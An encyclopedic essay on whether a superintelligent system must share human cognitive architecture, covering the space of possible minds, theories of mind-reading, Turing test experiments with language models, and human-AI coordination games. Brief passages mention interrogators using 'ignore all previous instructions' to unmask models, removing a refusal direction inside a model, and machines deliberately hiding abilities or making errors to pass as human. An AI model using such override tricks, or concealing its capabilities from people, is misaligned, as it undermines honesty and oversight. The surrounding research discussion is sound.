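# Whether a superintelligent system must share human cognitive architecture to be understood and to interact with people

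## What it means to share a cognitive architecture

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every cognitive domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its usual meaning in a 2014 book. People who imagine such a machine often assume that it could interact with humans, or that humans could understand it, only if its mind worked like a human mind.

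The assumption that a superintelligent system must share human cognitive architecture to be understood and to interact with people combines three claims. The first concerns interaction, which means exchanging words or actions with people so that the exchange achieves something. Interaction can succeed without either side knowing how the other works, as when a shepherd and a dog move a flock. The second concerns understanding, which means grasping a system's concepts, reasons or workings well enough to explain what it does. The third concerns prediction. A person may foresee what a system will aim at without foreseeing what it will do in detail, just as a taxi passenger can know that the driver is heading for the airport without knowing the route.

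In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) says that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Anyone can test this, but it gives odd results. A commuter who has learned that the 8:14 train is always late would count as understanding the train, even if he can't explain the delay. A physicist who can explain how dice tumble would fail the test because she can't predict how they will land.

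### Architecture, concepts and conventions

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind: its kinds of memory, learning, representation and control, as distinct from what it knows. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, describes a system as a fixed architecture plus variations that change over time, which in an agent are its memories. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), which compares two long-running computer architectures, describes an architecture as independent of the task, so an agent uses the same memories, processes and interfaces for chess as for cooking.

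One example is the Common Model of Cognition, researchers' attempt to describe what ACT-R, Soar and similar designs for human-like minds have in common. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs as a repeating cycle. Perception delivers information to working memory, a short-term store that holds the agent's picture of its situation and its goals. Procedural memory, the store of skills, tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action. That action changes working memory, and it may also retrieve a fact from declarative memory, start a movement or redirect perception. In humans one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, according to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), and planning is a long series of these cycles, with no separate planning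 module.

Laird and colleagues illustrate the difference between architecture and knowledge with a one-armed robot that has to put leftovers in a refrigerator. At first it opens and closes the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the episode, detects that it keeps closing a door it is about to open again, and learns not to. This changes the robot's knowledge but not its architecture. In the same sense, a surgeon and a six-year-old have the same architecture, apart from some developmental differences.

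There is some evidence that the Common Model fits actual people. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites brain scans of 200 people on seven tasks, in which activity across brain areas was correlated in ways consistent with the model's modules. But the model is coarse and deliberately leaves mechanisms open, so systems with quite different mechanisms could fit the same scans. Soar and ACT-R both fit the model, yet Soar has a separate memory for past episodes, while ACT-R keeps everything in one declarative store. When Soar cannot settle on an action, it also opens a "substate" in which it reasons about why it is stuck, and ACT-R has no such mechanism. Anyone who holds that a machine must share the human architecture therefore needs to say how closely.

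Two minds can also share things other than architecture, such as concepts or conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, and it succeeds only if both parties use it. British and French drivers have the same kind of brain but drive on opposite sides of the road. Russian speakers must specify whether a blue is light (*goluboy*) or dark (*siniy*), while English speakers can just say "blue". Rosenbloom defines a culture as the architecture of a group. Under that definition, a newcomer could fit the group's architecture without having the same kind of mind as its members.

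Systems with different architectures can also share concepts, at least in part. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to converse and carry out tasks. Its architecture is nothing like the Common Model's. Yet researchers have found patterns inside such models that match human concepts like sentiment, truth and refusal. Removing the refusal pattern made a model refuse much less often. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Xeno-Interpretability* and point out that most of the methods begin from a concept that a human has chosen. They suggest that a model may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which these methods might miss. Researchers could locate such a distinction, switch it on and off and measure the effects, and still be unable to say what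 it means.

Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on mathematics. The finite descriptions in any language can be listed and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An infinite set of internal states can be sorted into two groups in more ways than any such list can hold, so some of those ways have no description. This argument applies to an idealised model, since a real one has finitely many states. It also does not show that a trained network uses any of the indescribable distinctions, which the paper treats as an open empirical question.

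### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the structure of the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Humans occupy very little of it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different only because people judge the difference by comparison with other people. If their brains were placed side by side, an observer might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. Bostrom adds, however, that differences that look small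 can greatly affect how a brain functions.

Human minds cluster tightly because they share a common descent. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) describe the human brain's architecture and goals as complex structures that depend on the environments in which the species developed. Machines have no such shared ancestry to make them alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says in an essay on Read the Sequences that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

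Yampolskiy proves that the space of possible minds is infinite by taking a mind with a favourite number N, copying it, and changing the favourite to N+1, again and again. The proof works, but the minds it produces are nearly identical, so it doesn't show how different minds can be. Yampolskiy also argues that people can never fully understand some minds, because a human brain has finitely many states and those minds have far more. That is right if "fully" means state by state. But people can't understand a glass of water state by state either, and they still understand it well enough for most purposes.

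Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* points out that a claim about every possible AI is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. The assumption that a machine *must* share the human architecture is a claim about every possible AI, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. The same is true of the opposite view, that architecture never matters.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. People fall into it when they forget that human minds are only a small cluster among possible minds. One of Bostrom's examples is the vending machine that "is taking a long time to think about my hot chocolate". People who anthropomorphize may credit ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, with a mind. They may also underrate skills such as seeing and grasping, which come so easily to humans that they hardly look like skills. They can misjudge motives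 as well. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked whether an insect would. An evolved alien might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind could have only the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, applies the warning to present systems. He writes that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence does, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would.

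Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, agree that the networks behind AI assistants are very different from brains, but find the assistants "shockingly human-like". For instance, assistants voice frustration at hard tasks, though nobody trained them to. The paper's explanation is that a model learning to predict human writing must learn to simulate the people who write and the characters they write about. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Reasoning about that character in human terms can therefore be sound even when reasoning about the underlying network in human terms is not. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Assistants also make mistakes that would be odd in a person who is good at mathematics, such as insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which the paper attributes to the network's limited ability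 to simulate the character. If this account is right, the assistants' likeness to people comes from the training text and not from the architecture.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea that machines rise along a single scale of intelligence from below humans to above them. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them into one score. For any formula that rates a system at 3.56, another formula about as plausible would give it a quite different rating. Humans do well on the usual tests partly because humans chose them, and would do worse than dolphins on a test of echolocation.

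They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and capable of both deep insight and silly errors within one task. They call a system outwardly familiar if it acts like a person on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. An octopus is less familiar than a dog in both ways, but it is still an animal that has to find food and a mate, as people do, and AI doesn't have even that in common with us.

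Their best evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a photograph in ways people cannot see and make a classifier mislabel the object in it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. The programs usually give the same labels as people, but they rely partly on different features and so make different mistakes. These mistakes don't prove, as critics have claimed, that the programs never understood what they were labelling, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack general intelligence.

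Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as the architectures differ, which would make a superintelligence in the full sense unlikely. This prediction is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a system's abilities can be uneven and still all exceed human ones. Whether people keep some advantages may not matter much in practice, since, as Pachocki notes, a system needs to surpass only enough human capabilities to become very useful or very dangerous.

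### Simulation and the intentional stance

If inner likeness is in doubt, a lot depends on how people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an everyday example. Steve wants a banana. He believes there are none left at home and that the local grocery store has some, and he has just gone out. The task is to work out where he is going.

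One way to predict another mind is simulation, which uses one's own mind as a model. To predict what Steve will do when he wants a banana, an observer pretends to want one and to believe what Steve believes, then uses their own decision-making to work out what to do. If the result is a decision to walk to the shop, the observer attributes that decision to Steve. This takes very little knowledge of psychology, because the observer relies on their own decision-making instead of stored facts about how people's minds work.

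To simulate another mind, the observer's mind must be like it. Philosophers disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Alvin Goldman held that the pretended state must resemble the real one, and that resembling it must be part of its function. Susan Hurley argued that the observer must reuse the same type of mechanism that produced the original state, as when someone uses their own visual system to picture a banana that a friend is looking at. On either view, an observer whose machinery differs from the other person's will learn mainly about itself. Small differences are manageable. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for adjustments, such as for skill, though it is surely easier to imagine being worse at something than being better.

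Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, an observer predicts a thing's behavior by treating it, whatever it is made of, as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Dennett* describe the procedure as ascribing to the thing the beliefs it ought to have, then the desires it ought to have. Steve has seen his empty fruit bowl and has walked past the grocery store many times, so he ought to believe that the bowl is empty and know where the store is. Since he wants a banana, the sensible thing to do is go to the store. The observer reaches the same answer without assuming anything about what goes on in Steve's head.

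The two methods lead to different predictions if Steve is replaced by a household robot whose job is to keep the fruit bowl full. An observer using the intentional stance would again predict a trip to the shop, for the same reasons. An observer using simulation might predict the trip too, but would also attribute to the robot many traits it lacks, such as a reluctance to go out in the rain or a willingness to settle for an apple. Steve does have those traits, and an observer who assumed only that he acts sensibly would have missed them.

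*Instrumentalism 2*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, summarises a thought experiment by Dennett. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally matches Mary using a different design. All three are the same "intentional system", so an observer can apply the intentional stance to each in the same way. The observer still needs some idea of the system's goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that even an octopus's goals are hard for people to grasp, and an observer who has the goals wrong will predict that the system will sensibly pursue goals it does not have.

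The "theory-theory", a rival to simulation within psychology, holds that people understand other minds by applying a tacit theory of how minds work. An observer who did this would need a theory that fits robots, but would not need to resemble the robot.

### Necessary, helpful or irrelevant

On the question of shared architecture people take roughly three positions, and the same person may take different ones about interaction, understanding and prediction.

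Some hold that a machine must share human cognitive architecture to be understood. They argue that people learn what wanting and believing are from their own case and apply those words to others because others are like them. Without that likeness, the words have no clear meaning, however well the machine behaves. Yampolskiy's remark that two minds without common grounding do not understand each other seems to support this view. But the possible common ground he lists is a communication protocol, a culture and an environment, and two minds could share all of those without sharing an architecture. Defenders of the view have to show that the concepts of wanting and believing depend on that architecture.

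Others hold that shared architecture is helpful but unnecessary. It lets people simulate a system's thinking with little effort, but where simulation fails they can watch the system, study its design or work out its goals instead. Bostrom, for example, argues that predicting even a superintelligence whose thinking is opaque to people need not be hopeless, since they may know, among other things, what its designers wanted. The alternatives to simulation might fail, however, just when a machine becomes much more capable than the people studying it.

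The remaining view is that architecture is irrelevant, and that concepts, conventions and sensible behaviour are enough for a system to be understood and to interact with people. Sally is the philosophical case for this view, and the human-like AI assistant is the practical one. Its defenders have to account for the altered photographs, where an internal difference produced an error that no human would have made or expected. They can reply that people learn about such errors by observing them, as they learn about anything else, and don't need a shared architecture to do so. Whether that is good enough depends on how many errors people can tolerate discovering only after they happen.

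## The Turing test: whether a machine unlike us can pass for a person

One way to test whether a machine needs a human-like mind to interact with people is to have it talk with them. The British mathematician Turing (1950) proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual version today, a machine and a person of either sex both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which.

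The messages are typed because Turing wanted the game to ignore bodies. He also wanted to leave the machine's design as open as possible, and he allowed for machines that work even though their engineers can't explain how. Some critics pointed out that the nervous system is continuous, while a digital computer jumps from one definite state to another. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine whose exact answers a digital computer can't predict. If the interrogator asks for the value of π, the computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a little over half the time. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart, although they work on different principles.

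Turing saw that the game was harder on machines than on people. A man who tried to pass for a computer would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that ought to count as thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this a very strong objection, but answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. The test can therefore provide evidence that a machine is intelligent but not that it isn't, since a very capable machine could fail simply by being unlike a person. To pass, such a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, and Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low, though Turing doesn't comment on the error.

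Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. He did not think the lack of a body would be much of an obstacle, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some means of two-way communication. But he allowed that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might make it harder for people to be friends with it.

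### Why French thought only a human life would do

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist French (1990) thought Turing had badly underestimated this difficulty. He agreed that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do.

French begins with a parable. On a large Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers are trying to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a tossed pebble does that, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They give up and adopt the Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it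 also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. It is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and in French's view the Turing test is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

French's argument depends on what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious levels of a mind, particularly the network of associations that a person builds up over a lifetime. Some are plainly psychological measurements. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog", and an interrogator could time both contestants on a list of such pairs. Other subcognitive questions look ordinary, such as how plausible "Flugly" would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a favourite teddy bear or as the name of a glamorous film star. Most people would find it good for the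 bear and awful for the star, although they have never met the word before. French argues that this is because "Flugly" brings to mind "cuddly", "snugly" and "ugly", and that in a child's toy even ugliness is endearing, as in the tale of the Ugly Duckling.

He also asks people to rate dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but most people know that children like to hide under piles of them. A programmer can't enter all such answers in advance, because the supply of invented words and odd pairings is practically endless. The players can't agree to leave these questions out either, because intelligence involves drawing analogies and sorting things into categories, and any question that tests those abilities draws on the same associations. Body shape also affects these associations. Someone with eyes on their knees, but otherwise like everyone else, would have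 unusual associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and the right questions would reveal them.

Ten years later, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) turned the argument into a procedure. The interrogator first puts a long list of subcognitive questions to a large random sample of the population that the human contestant comes from. She then asks both contestants the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's. She can also ask the contestants to carry out small experiments on their own bodies. In one, they press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to part the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A designer of a robot hand would have no reason to copy this quirk, so the experiment would expose a robot.

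French's claim is narrower than the assumption that a machine must share human cognitive architecture. He says that intelligence in general needs some layer of unconscious associations, but not a human one. In his view, a machine mainly needs a human history to pass the test, along with a human body to live it in. People learn to connect leaves with hiding and bread with butter, so these connections are knowledge, not architecture. A machine that could learn them another way might pass without a human life or a human architecture.

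### Turney's word counts

The computer scientist Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to show that a machine could learn the answers to subcognitive questions from text. He agreed that the Turing test was too centred on humans and that a truly alien intellect would fail it. But he thought French was wrong to say that a machine without a body could not answer these questions as a person would.

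His program measured how often words appear together on the web, using the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million English pages. The measure is called pointwise mutual information. For two words *x* and *y* it is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ p(*x* and *y*) / (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ]

where p(*x* and *y*) is the probability that the two occur together. If they have nothing to do with each other, the fraction equals 1 and the measure is 0. The more often they keep company, the higher it rises. To compare several candidates for *y* with the same *x*, the program can drop p(*x*), which never changes, and the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order. That leaves p(*x* and *y*) / p(*y*), which is roughly the share of pages containing *y* that also have *x* close by.

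Since "Flugly" is an invented word, Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu". Of the 508,833 pages that mentioned both "teddy" and "bear", 421 had such a word within ten words of "bear". The figures were 4 out of 21,682 pages for an accountant in a movie and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. He had decided beforehand to score the lowest rate 1 and the highest 10, so "Flugly" scored 10 for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant and 1 for an actress, the order French had given. The program also rated radios as better musical instruments than banana peels but worse than coconut shells.

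Some of these answers rested on little evidence. The one page about a glamorous actress described an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Newly cut grass scored 10 as a smell because one page had it near "nice" and none had it near "bad". A wet bath towel scored 5 because the program found nothing either way. Turney relied on an informal survey to judge whether the answers were human-like. He also translated the questions into searches himself, which takes some human judgement, although he allowed himself only one attempt at each.

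French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the method on questions of their own. When they asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks scored highest. The program gave "lawyers as slimeballs" 1.06 out of 10, slightly less than "lawyers as kangaroos". It also rated twenty common first names as names for a father and then as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, and "John" came first in both, because text that mentions fathers usually mentions mothers too, and the program could not learn from its counts that fathers are men.

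French and Labiouse also argued that a clever interrogator could expose even a better program. She would try out her questions on the best program available, discard the ones it answered as people do, and keep the rest. To beat her, a machine would have to answer every possible subcognitive question like a human, and they thought a program using statistics about neighbouring words would most likely never do that.

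Their examples are enough to defeat Turney's program. But the argument about the clever interrogator is weaker than it seems, because few people could satisfy her either. French had already conceded that intelligent people from other cultures, or with disabilities, would fail his version of the test. Yet such people talk to the interrogator's neighbours every day, so a difference that a determined examiner can detect need not hinder interaction. Someone who grew up in a desert, for example, may have no feelings about piles of autumn leaves but can still hold a conversation about hiding places.

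### Language models take the test

Language models also learn from text, and they have done far better than Turney's program. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick which one was human. Participants took turns as the interrogator and as the person being questioned, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

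The researchers told some of the models to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was the human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B did so in 56%. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time, so people could not tell LLaMa from a person, and they picked GPT-4.5 more often than they picked the human. They picked the 1960s program ELIZA in only 23% of its games, which is good evidence that they were not just guessing. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model which was not given the persona, in 21%.

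GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played without the persona. They were told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and were given some recent news and details of the game, but no character to play. GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

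Most interrogators made small talk, and half the games included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Only 12% included tests of knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used well-known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Interrogators also tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. Turing's point about arithmetic now applies to almost every subject, since a model has to avoid showing most of what it has learned.

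Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. To avoid inventing a character themselves, they described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn between 18 and 35 who sometimes writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids balanced, textbook-like arguments. Bergen's remark may therefore already be out of date, although the researchers still had to ask for a persona.

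In the Finnish test, 36 people each questioned another participant and the model. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. 17 judges correctly identified which was the model, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games the result is also compatible with judges being right two times out of three. The length of the games slightly overstates how much questioning took place, because participants were answering someone else's questions while asking their own, and they typically asked only about five. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could write one of similar length, which removed a possible clue.

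*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from New Zealand. The researchers tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They brought participants to the University of Canterbury, put the interrogator and the human contestant in separate rooms, and let them talk for as long as they liked. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, played 37 games and fooled one interrogator. The researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games. Turing had proposed comparing the machine's success with the man's, and by that standard GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

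### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that models may have passed earlier tests because the interrogators had too little time. Their games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, but the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

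The choice of model and prompt is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo came out before any of the language models in Jones and Bergen's study, and the oldest of those did no better than ELIZA when it had no persona. The New Zealand prompt did include a character, a student at the university, but it required formal language, answers of no more than two sentences and frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also included an instruction to pause before answering. A language model can't time its own replies, so the answers would have arrived suspiciously fast unless the software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did. Jones and Bergen also ran the only controlled comparison of prompts, in which the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

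Local knowledge may also have helped the interrogators. In New Zealand the interrogator and the human contestant came from the same university, and the model had to pass as someone from there too. In San Diego, undergraduates playing against fellow undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. LLaMa with its persona won 45% of its games against the students and 65% of those on Prolific. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask about things like the latest slang and where to have lunch on campus.

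The outcome also depends on what interrogators believe about machines. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model. Some of the Americans who chose ELIZA as the human did so because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. A model can beat a real person by fitting the interrogator's idea of a human better than the person does. As people learn what machines can do, their ideas will change, so a model that passes now may fail in a later test.

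### What human text supplied

French expected questions about lived experience to reveal the machine, but in Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. They attribute this to the models' training text, which is full of descriptions of things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In the Finnish games, judges looked for signs that a witness had a body and was present in the physical world only 14 times, and were right as often as they were wrong.

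Some evidence supports French's claim about a rigorous test. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model had no trouble with climbing slang or facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers may be better than most people at judging whether someone has been frightened on a rock face. The interrogators in San Diego, Finland and New Zealand also did not follow French's procedure, which was to survey a population beforehand and bring a list of ratings. An interrogator who did so might still identify the best current models as machines.

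French's reason for the claim has held up less well. He thought that only a human life could supply the associations that conversation draws on, but human text has turned out to supply enough of them for ordinary conversation. People write about hiding in leaves and about the smell of fresh bread, and a model can learn from what they write. French also printed the answer to his puzzle about the ring fingers, so a model without hands could give that answer if its training included his paper.

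The text still came from people who had lived human lives. When colleagues told Turney that his program wasn't disembodied, because it had the whole web to consult, he replied that reading is not an adequate substitute for having a body. That is true, but much of what people learn through their bodies also seems to survive in writing. Language models can pass for people without sharing the human architecture because they have learned from a vast written record of human life. A machine that had never learned from such a record might be just as intelligent but have no idea what to say about teddy bears, and the experiments are no evidence that it could pass.

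Such a machine might still interact successfully with people, since interaction doesn't require them to mistake it for a human. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike the Turing test, these comparisons measure whether a machine can change opinions or raise money, and people can change their minds or donate while knowing they are dealing with a machine.

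Neither kind of success shows that people understand the machine. The interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 had not realised that it was a machine, and many participants could explain their verdicts only as a gut feeling. Turing did not expect conversation to bring understanding. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Prediction could be difficult for someone who saw only the machine's answers. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

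## Overcooked and Diplomacy: what a program needs in order to work with people

People interact through shared tasks as well as conversation. When they cook together, merge into traffic or carry a sofa down a staircase, each person has to fit their actions to the other's, often without speaking. Researchers study whether machines can do this by pairing programs with people in cooperative games and using the score to measure how well they work together.

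Many of the strongest game-playing programs learn by self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves, usually without any human examples. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, but in its simple form it usually doesn't produce excellent teammates for people.

### Why beating people is easier than helping them

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that self-play in such games leads towards a minimax equilibrium, a way of playing that secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. If the game is balanced, a program that plays this way won't lose on average, whoever the opponent is, so it needs no information about how people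 play.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small game trees to show what changes in a cooperative game. In each tree, the program goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the program's reward depends on both choices. The program plans as if the human will play perfectly.

In the competitive tree, a perfect opponent would always leave the program with as little as possible, so the program goes right, where it can expect 3. The human mistakenly goes right too, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want the same reward, and the best outcome, 8, is on the left. The program goes left and relies on the human to make the right move next. The human mistakenly goes left, and they get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. In both games the program wrongly assumed that the human would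 play perfectly, and it got 4 points more than it expected in the first and 7 fewer in the second.

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass on either side if their choices are compatible. In self-play, a program settles on one side and never has to learn about the other, because its partner is a copy that has settled on the same one. Bakhtin and colleagues' clearest example is language. If a program learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send any message, it would almost certainly not end up using English, even with unlimited computing power. It might be useless as a partner to an English speaker even if it communicated perfectly with its copies.

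This has happened on a small scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the two-player game, in which a team starts with eight hints and has to discard cards or complete a colour to earn more. Each hint therefore has to convey as much as possible. People tend to hint at cards that are ready to play, a habit that can emerge without discussion, according to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020).

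Programs trained together found a different solution. Carroll and colleagues describe a pair that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. This worked very well between the two programs. A human partner would understand the words of the hint, and the hint would be true, but without knowing the convention they would wonder what was special about the red cards and perhaps play the wrong one.

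One remedy is to make such codes useless during training. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so a program can be trained as though its partner may have the colours' names shuffled, which makes a code based on "red" fail. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a program trained this way, without data from human games, did significantly better with human partners than the best self-play program of the time. The human players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and the paper calls the figures preliminary.

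### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The researchers designed five kitchens, each posing a different challenge, such as a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and a divided one where neither can make soup alone.

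To teach a program about people, the researchers recorded pairs of humans playing together, about 16 usable games per kitchen. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy what people did in each situation, to make one model from each half of the recordings. One model served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

Some of the programs used no information about people. One learned by self-play, and another trained with a population of programs whose worst members were regularly replaced by altered copies of the best. A third calculated the best joint plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every step. The main program compared with these learned by trial and error alongside the first human model. The researchers also tested that human model itself as a player, as well as a planner that used it to predict the partner's actions.

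The self-play programs did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match the model that merely imitated people when paired with the simulated human. The program that had practised with a human model did much better with that partner. Even with a model of its partner, though, the planner got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong, while it performed well when the model was exact.

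Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of program. The program trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play and population programs. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of those two programs in the other two. In some cases it outscored pairs of humans.

The advantage was smaller than in the simulation, probably because real people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In the cramped room, a program carrying soup kept to one route even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Partners need to end up with compatible habits, but it doesn't matter which one adjusts.

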